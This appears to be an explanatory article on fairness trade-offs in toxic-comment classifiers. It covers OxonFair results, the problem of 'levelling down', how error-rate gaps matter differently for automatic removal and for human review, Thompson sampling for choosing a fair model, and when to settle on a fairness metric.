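| | Gap in toxic comments caught | Toxic comments caught (of 122) | Harmless comments flagged (of 878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 7.3 points | 91 | 219 |
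| OxonFair, maximising accuracy | 2.4 points | 27 | 13 |
| OxonFair, maximising F1 | 3.8 points | 60 | 88 |
| OxonFair, maximising balanced accuracy | 4.8 points | 87 | 204 |

All three versions satisfied the constraint, but they are very different classifiers. On Polish tweets, where the constraint concerned gender, two of the three exceeded the limit on the test data, with gaps of 7.3 and 8.5 points. The smaller group had only 13 toxic tweets in that test data. Giving OxonFair the true groups instead of estimates did not reliably improve the results, and Delaney and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the shortage of data.

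They also warn that changing scores according to a protected characteristic is a form of positive discrimination, which may be illegal or inappropriate in some settings. The toolkit doesn't support individual fairness, so it can't limit the effect of word swaps.

### Levelling down

The version with the smallest gap between religions caught only 27 of 122 toxic comments, while plain BERT caught 91. The gap shrank because this version misses most of the abuse aimed at every religion.

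Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who also worked on OxonFair, call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They object that many fairness methods reach equality by making the better-served group, or even every group, worse off. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to the view that equality is good in itself, because it is hard to say what has improved if nobody gains.

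Some users do benefit in this case, because the classifier also flags 206 fewer harmless comments. Shrestha and Srinivasan found a purer example, without that benefit, when they tested a method that repeats and deletes training tweets. In one version, the FPR for white-aligned tweets rose from 9.5% to about 31%, and the average for the other three communities rose from 21% to 35%. The gap fell by 60%, but the classifier flagged more harmless posts from both categories, and F1 scores fell.

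Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" through minimum rates. A site could require its classifier to catch at least 70% of the toxic comments about each group, and OxonFair can enforce such a rule. This protects a badly served group without holding back the others. But if the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly for that group, it can reach 70% only with a lower threshold, which removes more of the group's harmless posts. A site would need a maximum FPR for each group as well, and sometimes no threshold will meet both limits.

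### Automatic removal and human review

Suppose a site automatically deletes every flagged comment, so nobody checks for false positives before people's comments are removed. Of OxonFair's three versions, this site should prefer the one that maximises accuracy. That version would delete 13 harmless comments per 1,000, whereas the one that maximises balanced accuracy would delete 204. But the site would leave up a lot of abuse, which users would have to report.

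A second site sends flagged comments to moderators. A false positive takes some of a moderator's time, but moderators never see a toxic comment that the classifier misses. The balanced-accuracy version would send them 291 comments, 87 of them toxic. The accuracy version would send them 40, and 95 toxic comments would stay up without review. If the moderators have time to read the extra comments, the site should choose the balanced-accuracy version.

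The two sites should also compare groups differently. The first should care most about the FPR gap and the second about the FNR gap. In Wang and colleagues' results for BERT on Civil Comments, that changes which method looks best for every bias type:

| | Smallest FPR gap (automatic removal) | Smallest FNR gap (human review) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Group balance, 0.25 | Causal-Debias, 7.98 |
| Gender | Plain training, 0.03 | Dropout, 3.50 |
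| Religion | Group-class balance, 3.09 | CDA, 24.12 |

For religion, the best method for automatic removal has the worst FNR gap of all seven versions, at 33.14. Choosing by individual unfairness would instead favor CDA for race, group balance for gender and group-class balance for religion.

This table alone is not enough for a site to choose a method. For race, group balance beats plain training by about three harmless comments, and a method with a small gap between groups can still have a high error rate for everyone. The site also needs error rates measured at the threshold it will use, as Surana's results for scores above 0.99 showed.

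Some researchers argue that one type of error is worse in general. Shrestha and Srinivasan measure bias by FPR because they consider a false positive, which punishes an individual, worse than the harm a false negative does to the organisation. Their argument leaves out the harm a false negative does to the person the abusive comment attacks.

### Selecting a classifier as comments arrive

A site may have dozens of candidate models and too little labelled data to compare them. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, propose choosing among them while they work. Each model has a utility:

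utility = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

The gap is the difference between two groups in the share of comments flagged, and λ is how many points of accuracy the site would give up to reduce the gap by one point. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 88% and a gap of 10 points, while model B has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 2 points, and both cost the same. With λ = 0.25, A scores higher, 85.5 to 83.5. With λ = 1, B scores higher, 82 to 78. Kher and colleagues describe λ as a normative preference, so data cannot determine the right value.

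These accuracies and gaps are unknown at first, so the program learns about them through a procedure called Thompson sampling. For each model, it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy and over the share flagged in each group. When a comment arrives, the program draws a random value from each distribution, calculates every model's utility from the draws, and uses the model with the highest utility. It then updates that model's distributions with the result. A rarely used model has wide distributions, so its calculated utility is sometimes high enough that the program tries it again. As evidence builds up, the program uses the best model more and more often.

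Kher and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on 56 language models, using comments about two racial groups from the Civil Comments dataset. Each stream had 50,000 comments, drawn repeatedly from a set of 2,000. When only accuracy counted, the models it chose fell short of the best one by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 16.7 for using all the models in turn. When only the gap counted, the shortfalls were 0.5 and 12.9. Thompson sampling also beat the four other adaptive methods at every λ they tried. Across their datasets, it did less well when streams had 10,000 items or fewer and when labels arrived late.

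Real moderation would be harder than this test, in which the two groups were equally common. The theoretical limit on losses from misjudging the gap grows as a group becomes rarer, and is ten times as high for a group that appears in 0.5% of comments. The share of comments flagged is also a doubtful target when one group attracts more abuse. Kher and colleagues' method can use error rates instead, but only after the true labels arrive. A site that reviews only flagged comments would never get labels for the abuse it missed, so it could not measure its FNR.

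### Choosing the metric before or after tuning

All these tools let a developer try many options and compare the results. One objection is that before comparing options, a site should first decide what counts as fair with the people its errors affect. Otherwise, the developer can too easily find a metric that makes the method look good. If a useless method had an independent 50% chance of improving each of four metrics, it would improve at least one of them 94% of the time.

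The literature supports parts of this view. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) attributes the conflict to the blunt use of fairness measures and recommends first identifying the source of unfairness in the particular setting. For example, if a classifier over-flags a dialect because annotators misread it, swapping identity words does not address the cause. Delaney and colleagues add that algorithm designers are not always the right people to decide policy, and they want policymakers and domain experts to choose the fairness measure.

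Gupta and colleagues point out that people may not know what they prefer until they see what they would have to give up for it. Someone might ask for equal detection rates, then change their mind after learning that the classifier would catch 27 toxic comments instead of 91.

A site could first agree on which harms matter and what level of each is intolerable, then show people the frontier of trade-offs on validation data, and finally test the chosen classifier once on new comments. Consultation may still not produce a single metric, because the same person can be harmed by both kinds of error. A gay user can lose a harmless post to a false positive and also read abuse that the same classifier missed.
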